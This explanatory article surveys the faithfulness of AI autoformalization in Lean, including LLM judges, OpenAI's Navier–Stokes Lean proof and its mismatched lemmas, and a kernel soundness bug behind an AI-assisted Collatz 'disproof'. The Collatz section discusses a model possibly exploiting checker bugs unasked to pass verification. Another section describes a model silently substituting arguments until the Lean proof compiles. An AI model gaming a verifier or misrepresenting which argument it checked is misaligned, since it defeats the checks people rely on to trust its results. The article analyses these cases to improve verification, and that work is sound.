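Herald's 97% came from a language-model judge. One model translates the Lean statement back into English, and another decides whether the result matches the original problem. Ospanov and colleagues had Lean experts check translations of the original test set as well:

| Translator | Attempts per problem | Faithful according to the model judge | Faithful according to human experts |
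|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |

The judge's score is too high with 128 attempts and too low with one. The paper suggests that the judge hallucinates more when there are more attempts, but a simpler explanation is that it has more chances to accept a wrong translation. A score with 128 attempts normally counts a problem as translated if any attempt passes, whereas the experts checked only the first attempt that compiled, meaning that Lean could read it and found no type errors.

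Suppose a judge wrongly approves 2% of bad translations, independently each time. Given 128 bad translations of one problem, it approves at least one with probability 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92%. The model and human figures are therefore not strictly comparable. A system that keeps translating a question until a judge approves can likewise end up accepting a bad translation.

Newer judges still accept many wrong statements. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) tested several judges on two sets of statements already labelled right or wrong. One set covers identities between special functions and includes deliberately altered statements. The other, ProofNet, consists of undergraduate exercises.

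| Method | Wrong statements accepted, special functions | Right statements flagged, special functions | Wrong statements accepted, ProofNet | Right statements flagged, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 of 289 | 12% | 44 of 204 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 of 289 | 18% | 26 of 204 | 8% |
| Model judges with mechanical checks | 5 of 289 | 45% | 14 of 204 | 15% |

The combined method accepts the fewest wrong statements, but on special functions it also flags almost half of the right ones, which then need repair or human review. When GPT-5.5 judged 16 statements at a time, it accepted 45 wrong statements about special functions instead of 28. Judges also usually give one verdict on a whole statement. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) notes that this does not show which part is unfaithful.

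### What back-translation can catch

In Mei and Douglas's version of back-translation, the translator receives the Lean statement and its definitions but not the comments, because they might reveal what the formalizer meant to write. A second model then compares the resulting English with the source. This comparison can expose a missing condition, a changed domain or a reversed inequality.

Translating a Lean statement back into English is less useful when the English reads correctly but the Lean means something else. A translator could write natural-number subtraction as ordinary "n − 5 = 0", or Mathlib's power 1/3 as "the cube root of r". Either translation would match the question, so a reader could miss the error unless the translator explained the Lean convention.

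Back-translation can also miss contradictory assumptions. Mei and Douglas describe a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals that passed as faithful. It included one assumption that a list of zeros was complete and another that specified the list's order, and the two could not both hold. Each looked reasonable in English, and no one noticed the contradiction until someone reviewed the proof.

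Back-translation can introduce errors of its own, so Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) skipped it in *KELPS*, a translation system, and had a model grade the formal statement directly.

Mechanical checks can detect some of these gaps. Mei and Douglas evaluate both sides of an identity at sample points, which can expose a wrong sign but may miss an isolated point where the identity fails. To test for vacuity, they replace the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and check whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

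### What retrying against the compiler repairs

A translation can fail visibly, when Lean rejects it, or silently, when it compiles but means something different from the original problem. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (Dai, Yan and Lin, 2026) counts these failures separately. DeepSeek V4-Pro translated 186 problems from a revised version of ProofNet, and Claude Opus 4.7 compared each translation with a reference statement. If a translation didn't compile, Opus judged whether it would be equivalent to the reference once repaired.

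In each cell below, the first number is for a single attempt. The second is for a run in which the translator could retry up to three times after receiving the compiler's error messages.

| | Equivalent to the reference | Not equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | Success: 95, then 131 | Semantic error only: 16, then 10 |
| Does not compile | Type error only: 61, then 41 | Both kinds of error: 14, then 4 |

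Retrying fixed 23 of the 61 translations whose only fault was a type error. Two other methods that use the compiler also fixed 23. Sixteen problems kept a type error under every method, usually because the translator had invented a plausible Mathlib name. The compiler can report that a name does not exist, but not which name the translator needed. Such failures waste time but don't mislead anyone, because Lean will not accept a proof of a statement that does not type-check.

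After retries, 10 of the 141 compiling statements (7%) were semantically wrong, compared with 16 of 111 (14%) before. The net drop of six came from 14 of the original errors becoming successes and eight new errors appearing. The compiler's messages cannot explain those 14 successes, since a statement that compiles produces no error message. Perhaps the second run began from different drafts, or Opus reached different verdicts.

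Only two problems still had a semantic error after retries, and the reference was wrong in both. One problem is to prove that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is not an integer. The reference instead adds n copies of 1/(n + 2), giving n/(n + 2). The reference is also false as printed, because the sum is 0, an integer, when n = 0.

In the other problem, a polynomial p is a zero divisor exactly when some non-zero constant b gives b·p = 0. The reference expresses "p is a zero divisor" as "p divides 0", which is true of every polynomial because p·0 = 0. It therefore implies that every polynomial has such a constant, which is false for p = 1. The translator had stated both problems correctly, but Opus marked the translations as different from the reference.

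Dai and colleagues conclude that, apart from these two, no semantic error persisted across all the methods. But someone who sees only one translation may still encounter an error that only some methods produce. Opus also assigned the labels, and no expert checked them. On the original miniF2F, it marked 24 of 244 translations as having only a semantic error, and some of these may be faithful translations of problems that the reference had simplified.

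### Misreading and mistranslating

A semantic error can begin before the translator writes any Lean. For *StepFun-Formalizer*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had two Lean experts examine 100 machine-written statements and divided the common errors into two groups. In one, the model misreads the problem, for example by adding or dropping a condition. In the other, it understands the problem but mistranslates it, by choosing the wrong Lean object, getting the logical structure wrong or leaving a type undeclared. GPT-4o then sorted the errors in about 10,000 statements the same way.

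In one example, donuts are sold by the dozen at $7.49 a dozen, and the goal is to find the lowest cost of at least 550 donuts, which is 46 × $7.49 = $344.54. Kimina's statement defines n as the number of donuts, requires n to be a multiple of 12 and at least 550, and multiplies n by $7.49. This applies the price of a dozen to each donut, so the lowest cost becomes $4,134.48. A version of Claude interpreted the problem correctly but used a Lean function that doesn't exist, an error the compiler can catch. Kimina's statement also had a type error, but fixing it would not have corrected the price.

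The boundary between the groups is uncertain. Wu and colleagues count a missing condition as a misreading, whereas *Formal Conjectures* counts it as a translation error. The finished statement doesn't show whether the model missed the condition in the problem or left it out of the translation.

There is better evidence that thinking about the problem first helps. Wu and colleagues trained their model on examples that restate and analyse a problem before formalizing it. They counted a translation as correct if Lean could automatically prove it equivalent to a reference translation. On the ProverBench benchmark, the model produced a correct translation within 16 attempts for 37.9% of problems, but for only 25.3% when trained without these examples.

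### The best scores published in 2026

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest scores of 2026, on 227 statements from university textbooks. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 83% on one attempt, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also graded the translations, although it is older than the other two models and a weaker translator.

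| System | Statements | Faithful | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 227 from textbooks | 83% | GPT-5.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same 227 | 83% | GPT-5.2 |
| Aristotle | 59 of the 227 | 80% | Majority of three people |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro with retries | 186 from ProofNet | 70% | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| GPT-5.2 with search and Lean feedback | The same 227 | 58% | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |

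The true rate for the two newest models may be higher. A second review classified only 4 of their 54 rejected translations as translation errors. If that review and GPT-5.2's acceptances are both correct, the two models together translated about 94% of the statements faithfully. But the reviewers were GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and Opus was also one of the systems under test. Zhang and colleagues validated the review against human labels only for an older system, so no person has confirmed the 94% figure.

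The human-judged figure in the table is Aristotle's 80% (47 of 59). Human verdicts are inexact too, as pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of these cases. In one case, the Lean statement explicitly included the claim that a map is injective, but the fact that the map is a homomorphism was implied only by its type. Two reviewers rejected the statement because the homomorphism property was not explicit, and the third accepted it.

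With Lean feedback, the GPT-5.2 system produced translations that compiled for 87% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 58%. People also reviewed the 67 compiling translations that the judges rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. The judges rejected nearly half of the extra translations that compiled because of Lean's feedback, a less favourable result for retrying than Dai and colleagues found.

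Scores also depend on the judge's instructions. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) instructs its judge to be "NOT PICKY". The labels can also be wrong. Mei and Douglas had an expert review statements that their method had flagged, and found 61 defects among *Beyond Compilation* items labelled correct, though some of these may be in the source text.

As with the Erdős problems, unfaithful statements can be more common among the proofs an asker receives than among all translations. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) reports that 10% of the statements a small prover proved from MATH-500, a set of mostly easier problems, were unfaithful, compared with 75% from the 2024 AIME and 88% from the 2025 AIME. The AIME percentages are based on very few proofs, apparently 16 for 2024 and 8 for 2025.

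## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a paper and a repository of Lean code on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. The paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), announces that such a breakdown, or blow-up, is possible. An unreleased model, running as about 10,000 agents at once, reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

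Anyone can run the Lean proof, which according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* "removes the need to take the company's word for the mathematics". This is true of the theorem proved in Lean if its formal statement is faithful, but running the code doesn't check the paper's argument, because the Lean proof could reach the same theorem by a different argument.

### Which problem the theorem answers

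The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Two concern fluid in all of three-dimensional space, and the other two concern a flow that is periodic in every direction.

| Statement | Setting | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth starting flow has a smooth solution for all time |
| B | Periodic | None | The same |
| C | All of space | Allowed | Some smooth starting flow and smooth force have no such solution |
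| D | Periodic | Allowed | The same |

OpenAI's repository *NavierStokesAndEuler* describes its two main Navier–Stokes theorems as C and D. In C, for every positive viscosity there are smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy exists for all time. D is the periodic version, without the energy condition.

Statement C is weaker than blow-up without a force. C allows a force of zero, so an unforced blow-up would prove it, but C leaves open whether an unforced flow can blow up. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the proof apparently eligible for the prize, though only through a "controversial loophole". According to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, the unforced question interests mathematicians more. As with Erdős problem 124, the theorem matches a published wording, and the disagreement is about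 whether that wording captures what people most wanted to know. In November 2026, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed an unforced blow-up. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

A formal statement of C needs particular care because C is the claim that no solution exists. Every extra requirement on solutions makes C and D easier to prove, and A and B harder. If a formalizer accidentally imposed two requirements that no flow can meet at once, C would be trivially true.

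The problem has many conditions that a Lean version must state correctly. The Formal Conjectures library already had a Lean version of all four statements, Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*. In its version of C, the starting velocity must fall off faster than any power of the distance, and the force must do so in both space and time. In the periodic case, the pressure must repeat too, which the Clay Institute specified only in an erratum. The time derivative at the first instant must use only later times, because Lean's ordinary derivative would also use the velocity at negative times, before the problem begins. Lean also sets a derivative to 0 where none exists, so the divergence, which must be 0 for an incompressible fluid, comes out as 0 wherever the velocity has no derivative. The statement therefore needs a separate condition that the velocity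 is smooth.

In March 2025, Kim Morrison pointed out in the Zulip Chat Archive that an earlier public project's final statement was "existence or breakdown" for a problem that already included the initial data. If breakdown means that no smooth solution exists, one of the two must hold for any given data, and we would learn nothing about fluids from a proof. In January 2026, after someone said he had used that project's formulation, Tomas Skrivan wrote there that he still thought it was wrong, partly because a solution's T, apparently the time up to which it lasts, was a real number and therefore always finite.

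OpenAI's announcement and the repository's description do not name anyone who wrote or reviewed the formal statements of C and D. The announcement credits GPT-6 Astra with the formalization, so the same AI may have done both the formalizing and the proving. The repository includes instructions for comparator, the statement-matching tool, but when run on OpenAI's own challenge files, it only confirms that the proof matches OpenAI's version of the problem. To check that version, an outsider would have to read those files or supply an independent statement.

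Mathematicians may well have done this without publishing a report. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thought a badly encoded problem statement was more likely than a Lean bug, and added that "presumably" people had checked the statement carefully by now. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled that the problem was solved. He evidently accepts C as an answer, but his remark is not a review of the Lean statement.

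### Two small examples

In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) assume that the theorem itself is formalized faithfully and ask instead whether the Lean proof translates the written proof. They begin with two exchanges in which a user gives GPT-6 Astra a short written proof and asks for the same argument in Lean.

The first theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof uses the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are non-negative. Both are wrong. At x = 0 the product is −1 but the polynomial is 1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which proves the theorem because neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1. GPT-6 Astra found this factorization and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who knew only that the Lean code compiled could have concluded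 that the written proof was right.

In the second example, the written proof and the Lean proof are both correct, but they use different arguments, so checking the Lean proof does not check the written one. The theorem is that if A is a real symmetric matrix, the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is at least 0. The written proof changes the basis so that A becomes diagonal, and the trace is then the sum of the squares of that diagonal matrix's diagonal entries. The Lean proof instead multiplies out A² and uses symmetry to show that the trace is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. For a 2 × 2 matrix with a and d on the diagonal and b in the other two places, that sum is a² + 2b² + d².

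These are single exchanges, so they don't show how often such substitutions happen. Bastounis and colleagues attribute them to a procedure in which an AI revises its Lean proof, with the written proof as a guide, until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the proof establishes the theorem, but nothing in the procedure checks whether it follows the original reasoning. If that reasoning contains an error, a literal translation can never pass, so the AI has to find another argument.

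### Lemma 8.6 and equation (10.19)

Bastounis and colleagues compare OpenAI's paper with its repository and describe two mismatches in detail. The first concerns Lemma 8.6, which involves a smooth function F on a torus (a square with its opposite edges joined) and N, the derivative in one fixed direction. N⁻¹F is the function with average zero whose derivative in that direction is F. The paper's lemma bounds the size of N⁻¹F and its first m derivatives in terms of the size of F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 derivatives of F.

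The difference comes from how the two proofs add up an infinite series. In both, F is a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole-number frequencies. Undoing N divides each wave by a number that can be as small as a multiple of 1/|k|, so it can enlarge the wave by a factor proportional to |k|. Taking m derivatives can add a factor of |k|^m. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4), so the terms after both steps shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the sum of such terms is finite. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires one more derivative.

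By this count the paper's bound is correct, and the Lean bound is a looser one that follows from it. The looser bound does not affect the theorem, because F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order, and the kernel has also checked the later steps in Lean. But the Lean code does not verify the paper's m + 4, because the looser bound does not imply it.

The second mismatch is in equation (10.19), which belongs to a proof that two solutions of the same Navier–Stokes problem must be identical. The proof bounds an integral, taken around the edge of a ball of radius R, that involves the difference w between the solutions' velocities and the difference between their pressures. In the bounds below, B measures the size of w in and around the ball, A measures the size of its gradient there, and C is a constant that does not depend on R.

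| Version | Upper bound on the integral |
|---|---|
| Paper | (C/R) · [(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)] |
| Lean | C · [(B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)] |

The last terms are the same once multiplied out. The other terms differ because the Lean bound contains A. The paper bounds B in terms of A, but recovering (10.19) from the Lean version would require a bound in the other direction.

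The argument also changes here. The paper cites a published theorem about Riesz transforms, the operators that recover the pressure from the velocities. The Lean proof instead bounds a function by its gradient, which introduces A, and then uses a simpler fact about Riesz transforms. GPT-6 Astra may have chosen this route because a Lean proof needs a formal proof of everything it uses, and these ingredients were easier to prove. The Lean bound is also stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time in the interval, while the paper's bound holds only at almost every time.

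If the two solutions are identical, w is zero and both inequalities are trivially true. The paper's derivation of (10.19), which has to work without assuming that w is zero, remains unchecked.

Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra what they suspected about both passages, and it described each mismatch in just over three minutes. Confirming the mismatches by hand was slow. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI has confirmed it. The team also expects substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but has done only a preliminary check of that proof.

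### Is the theorem true, and is the paper right?

The mismatches have little bearing on whether the theorem is true. If the formal statement of C is faithful and the kernel is sound, C is true, however little the Lean proof resembles the paper. Bastounis and colleagues accept this and say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Reed's (2026) *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error* quotes an interview in which Hansen said that both versions might well provide a solution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that he thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

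OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because one model found the written proof and another produced the Lean version. But if the two versions are different proofs, Lean has checked only the second, and the paper still needs the same scrutiny as any other paper.

OpenAI describes the repository as "formalizations of the results presented in" the two papers, and how far this overstates the match depends on how one reads it. Reed writes that OpenAI presents the proofs as identical. The phrase can also mean that only the main theorems match, which the mismatched lemmas don't contradict. Still, many readers will have assumed that Lean had checked the paper line by line.

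A correct formal proof is some evidence that the written proof is correct, though far weaker evidence than a check of the written argument itself. A written proof of a false theorem must contain an error, and the formal proof rules out that possibility by showing that the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a correct formal proof gives no evidence about whether the written proof is correct.

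Applying statement matching to every numbered lemma in the paper, as well as to the main theorem, would partly solve this problem. GPT-6 Astra could not then have replaced m + 4 with m + 5. It could still have proved a lemma by a different argument, as in the matrix example, but readers would know that every numbered result in the paper was true. However, somebody would have to check many more formal statements for faithfulness.

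A project at Meta shows how badly this can fail when AI systems do most of that checking. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into a Lean library of 45,000 declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined it. Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results proved in the algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Mathlib.

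The paper's correctness matters because mathematicians hoped to learn from it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but can learn very little from it. Even its general strategy is in dispute. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's work relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, but experts cited by IT之家 in October thought the resemblance might be superficial. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, announced in November 2026, may present the same problem because it also lacks a readable account.

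### Ambiguity and the arithmetical hierarchy

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of autoformalization. Their example is a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one polynomial p and defines n as the least natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

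The identity is school algebra, but the remark makes sense only if n exists. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, no such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. Lean can still accept a careless formalization of the remark. Mathlib's operation for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the identity holds. This hides the textbook's mistake, just as natural-number subtraction hides a negative result by returning 0.

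To avoid this, the formalizer has to know whether n exists, and the arithmetical hierarchy measures how hard that is. The hierarchy classifies yes-or-no questions about natural numbers by how many times "there is" and "for all" alternate when the question is written out. A program can always answer the questions at the bottom. The halting problem, whether a given program ever stops, is on the first level because it can be written as "there is a step at which the program stops." Whether a program runs forever on some input is on the second level because it can be written as "there is an input such that, for all steps, the program is still running." Each level above the bottom contains questions that no program could always answer, even if it could look up the answer to any question on the level below.

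Whether n exists is a second-level question, because n must make the polynomial nonzero for all x₁, …, x_k. The proof that this question is as hard as any on that level uses the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem, about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations. For any program, there is an equation with nine unknowns that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. An algorithm that could always decide whether the textbook's n exists could therefore decide whether a program runs for ever on some input, which is impossible even for an algorithm that is given answers to the halting problem. Bastounis and colleagues construct similar examples at every higher level by adding more alternations to the definition of n. They conclude that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem on a fixed level of the hierarchy.

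The result applies to a translator that must always either translate faithfully or correctly report that no faithful translation is possible. It does not apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know", or to one that makes the assumption explicit by writing "if such an n exists, then the identity holds".

A formalizer may also not need to know that n exists to translate the question. They could write "there is a least such n, and the identity holds for it". If n does not exist, the statement is false and Lean will never accept a proof of it. The prover would then have to determine whether n exists, and nobody expects a prover to settle every question. Bastounis and colleagues would presumably object that a sentence about a number that doesn't exist has no meaning to translate. But a false formal statement would serve the asker better than a true one with a hidden default value.

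A worst-case result of this kind implies little about how often translators fail on ordinary texts. No program can decide for every program whether it halts, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. Lean normally requires such a proof before it accepts a recursive definition. An author who defines a number as "the least n such that" usually gives a reason why such an n exists, and the formalizer can translate that reason. If the author gives no reason, a human formalizer has no general method for finding one either.

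The theorem also does not explain the mismatch in Lemma 8.6 in OpenAI's repository, because m + 4 and m + 5 derivatives are both exact conditions, with no ambiguity. Rewarding a system only for code that compiles does not favor the paper's condition over the other.

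## The Collatz "disproof" that rested on a checker bug

In July 2026, the Lean kernel accepted an invalid proof. The cases discussed so far raised doubts about what a theorem meant or which argument Lean had checked, but gave no reason to doubt the kernel itself.

The supposed theorem was that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually reaches 1. A disproof would have to show that some number never does, either because its sequence grows without limit or because it enters a loop that doesn't include 1.

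On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Leonardo de Moura describes what followed in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). He created Lean and is the chief architect of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a small proof of False, Lean's name for a proposition that has no proof, and reported the bug. The developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day in Lean 4.32.2.

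### What the kernel failed to check

The bug was in how the kernel handled inductive types. A user declares an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. Some declarations are nested, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel replaces a nested declaration with a simpler auxiliary one, which can drop some arguments. Before the fix, the kernel never checked the dropped arguments, so a declaration could contain nonsense there and still pass.

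Ordinary Lean users could not have triggered this bug by accident, because the part of Lean that translates their text for the kernel catches such bad declarations first. Kumar's file used a metaprogram, a program that runs while Lean builds the file, to send the declaration straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms, but de Moura rejects this because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. In his view, the kernel therefore has to catch bad declarations on its own.

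De Moura calls this an implementation bug, meaning that Lean's logical rules were fine and the kernel's code failed to apply them.

### Why everything follows from one contradiction

Suppose a checker has accepted proofs of both a statement A and its negation. For any statement B, "A or B" follows from A. But A is false according to the second proof, so B must be true.

The argument is even shorter in Lean, where "not C" means a function that turns any proof of C into a proof of False. Someone who has a proof of False can write a function that ignores its input and returns that proof. If C is the Collatz conjecture, this function disproves it. Lean also has a rule that derives any proposition from False, so the same bug could have produced a proof that the conjecture is true.

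Kumar's file had none of the usual warning signs. It contained no "sorry", and according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-72844*, a public record of the vulnerability, the resulting proof of False depends on no axioms. The contradiction came from a type declaration that the kernel had accepted as valid, so Lean's list of axioms did not reveal the problem.

Statement matching would not have helped either. The release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026) warn that the bug can be exploited even when the user runs comparator. Comparator would correctly confirm that the theorem matched the one in the challenge file, then pass the proof to a kernel with the same bug. It does protect against some other kernel bugs, including one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug, fixed in Lean 4.32.1 (2026) on 22 July, can be exploited only by a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel,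 and comparator keeps the two apart.

### The second checker

Kumar's file also passed Nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda checked the arguments that the official kernel had skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. It failed to verify a type name in expressions that extract one component from a structured object. The file passed both kernels because Nanoda wrongly accepted the part that the official kernel never inspected.

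Jeremy Chen had already reported the Nanoda bug, and the fix was about a week old when Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. An up-to-date copy of Nanoda would therefore have rejected the disproof. A third checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied the kernel's treatment of inductive types.

Checking the proof with a second kernel did not help here, even though Nanoda and the official kernel did not share a bug. A second kernel works well against accidental errors, because a proof that happens to hit a bug in one kernel will rarely hit a different bug in the other. But a prover that looks for bugs can combine one from each kernel in a single file.

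Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, draws a harsher conclusion. Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He thinks storing proofs for such checkers wastes memory. In the design he prefers, the programming language ensures that only the kernel's rules can create a theorem, so the system doesn't need to store the proof.

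After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for other mistakes in the Lean kernel. According to de Moura, Nanoda caught every mistake Selsam had found by 1 August. These were tests with known bugs, so they don't strictly contradict Paulson's claim, but they show that a second checker can catch bugs that the first one misses. Stored proofs are also more useful when the prover is an untrusted AI, because the asker can check them without running the prover's code next to the kernel.

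Paulson also criticizes Lean's kernel for doing too much. Isabelle builds inductive types and recursive functions outside the kernel, from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in that work cannot produce a contradiction. Lean builds inductive types into the kernel, which is where the Collatz bug was.

### Three explanations for the timing

It is odd that a file published on 25 July relied on a Nanoda bug that Chen had reported only days earlier. De Moura gives three possible explanations:

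- Kumar believes that it was a coincidence.
- Kumar cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of the Nanoda bug.
- Joachim Breitner, a developer at the Lean FRO, suggests that models had become strong enough to find such bugs, so several came to light at about the same time.

The second explanation accounts for only one of the two bugs the model needed. The model could have learned from a report what Nanoda failed to check, but nobody had yet reported the bug in the official kernel. Breitner's explanation fits the other discoveries of that summer, including Hulin's on 22 July, but it explains the number of bugs better than the use of this particular one in Nanoda. Both explanations could be true, since a strong model could have found the Lean bug by itself and read about the Nanoda bug.

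De Moura doesn't report what Kumar asked the model to do. If Kumar asked it to look for a bug, the case was a successful security test. If he asked only for a proof or disproof of the conjecture, the model cheated without being told to, which would be more worrying for anyone planning to rely on checked answers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote in December that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only "publicity stunts" made to look that way.

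### Is proof checking solved?

Nothing in de Moura's account suggests that Kumar's formal statement was wrong, and a faithful one would have been just as easy to "prove". Of the four links between a proof and an answer, only the soundness of the checker failed. People who say that proof checking is solved and that only the formal statements need attention are therefore exaggerating.

They are nearly right, though. Breitner writes that the Lean community had found very few soundness bugs in the many years before 2026. A soundness bug is also easier to recover from than a misformalization. Once the developers have fixed the kernel, anyone can recheck old proofs automatically. Misformalizations have to be found and corrected one statement at a time, usually by someone who knows the subject.

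The Collatz disproof was also bound to attract scrutiny because the problem is famous. An invalid proof of a dull lemma, or of a safety property that everyone expected to hold, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, rejects both the view that a Lean proof is certainly correct and the view that Lean checks mean little because the kernel has had bugs and AIs will exploit them. It mentions that three of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 have been retracted because of a sign error. About 45% of the 722 came with Lean code, but none of the three did. Three papers are too few to prove much, but a sign error is the kind of mistake that a sound kernel rejects.

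### Stricter checks and more bugs

The first fix made the kernel check the arguments it had been skipping. A later fix, in Lean 4.33.1 (2026), rejects a wider class of suspicious declarations. The same release also added a check on the recursion and induction rules that the kernel generates when a user declares an inductive type. The kernel used to install these rules without rechecking them, and now it verifies that they are consistent with their stated types.

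By then, people using AI had found several more ways to make the kernel accept a proof of False. The table lists the main bugs that Lean's release notes describe for July and August.

| Fixed | What was wrong in the official kernel | Who found it | Did Nanoda accept the bad proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | It accepted some definitions with undeclared variables | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated |
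| 28 July | It skipped arguments in nested types | Kumar, with AI assistance | Only an old version did, through another bug |
| 21 August | Its answer to whether two expressions were equal could depend on earlier questions | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | No |
| 21 August | It could misjudge whether an expression was a proposition | Not stated | Yes |
| 21 August | A counter could overflow and corrupt memory | Not stated | No |

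The fourth bug is the most troubling for anyone who relies on two checkers. The two programs had different bugs in the Collatz case, but the release notes suggest that this one affected both, though probably not lean4lean. De Moura's statement that Nanoda had caught everything was therefore out of date within three weeks.

Nanoda has had other soundness bugs. Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* preserves one of them in the Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests for Lean checkers. A file submitted for checking includes the recursion rules for each type, and the checker should work out the correct rules itself and compare them with the submitted ones. Nanoda compared the submitted rules with themselves, so they always matched. The test gives the natural numbers a wrong rule that allows a proof of False. Every new checker can now run this test and the Collatz one.

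The Lean FRO also changed the online version of comparator to run Nanoda by default and follow Nanoda's updates daily, which would have stopped Kumar's file from passing.

A sound kernel is only part of the software that people see. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The security company had found the flaw that allowed this, in a function that cuts pieces out of text, while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. It stresses that the kernel was not at fault.

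### Checkers with proofs of their own soundness

Fixing bugs one by one doesn't show that none are left. Breitner thought the solution was a checker that has been proved never to accept a false statement. Carneiro had been working towards this with lean4lean for years and had found one soundness bug in the process. But his proof did not yet cover inductive types, which is why it had not exposed the Collatz bug. De Moura expects that finishing that part of the proof would have exposed it.

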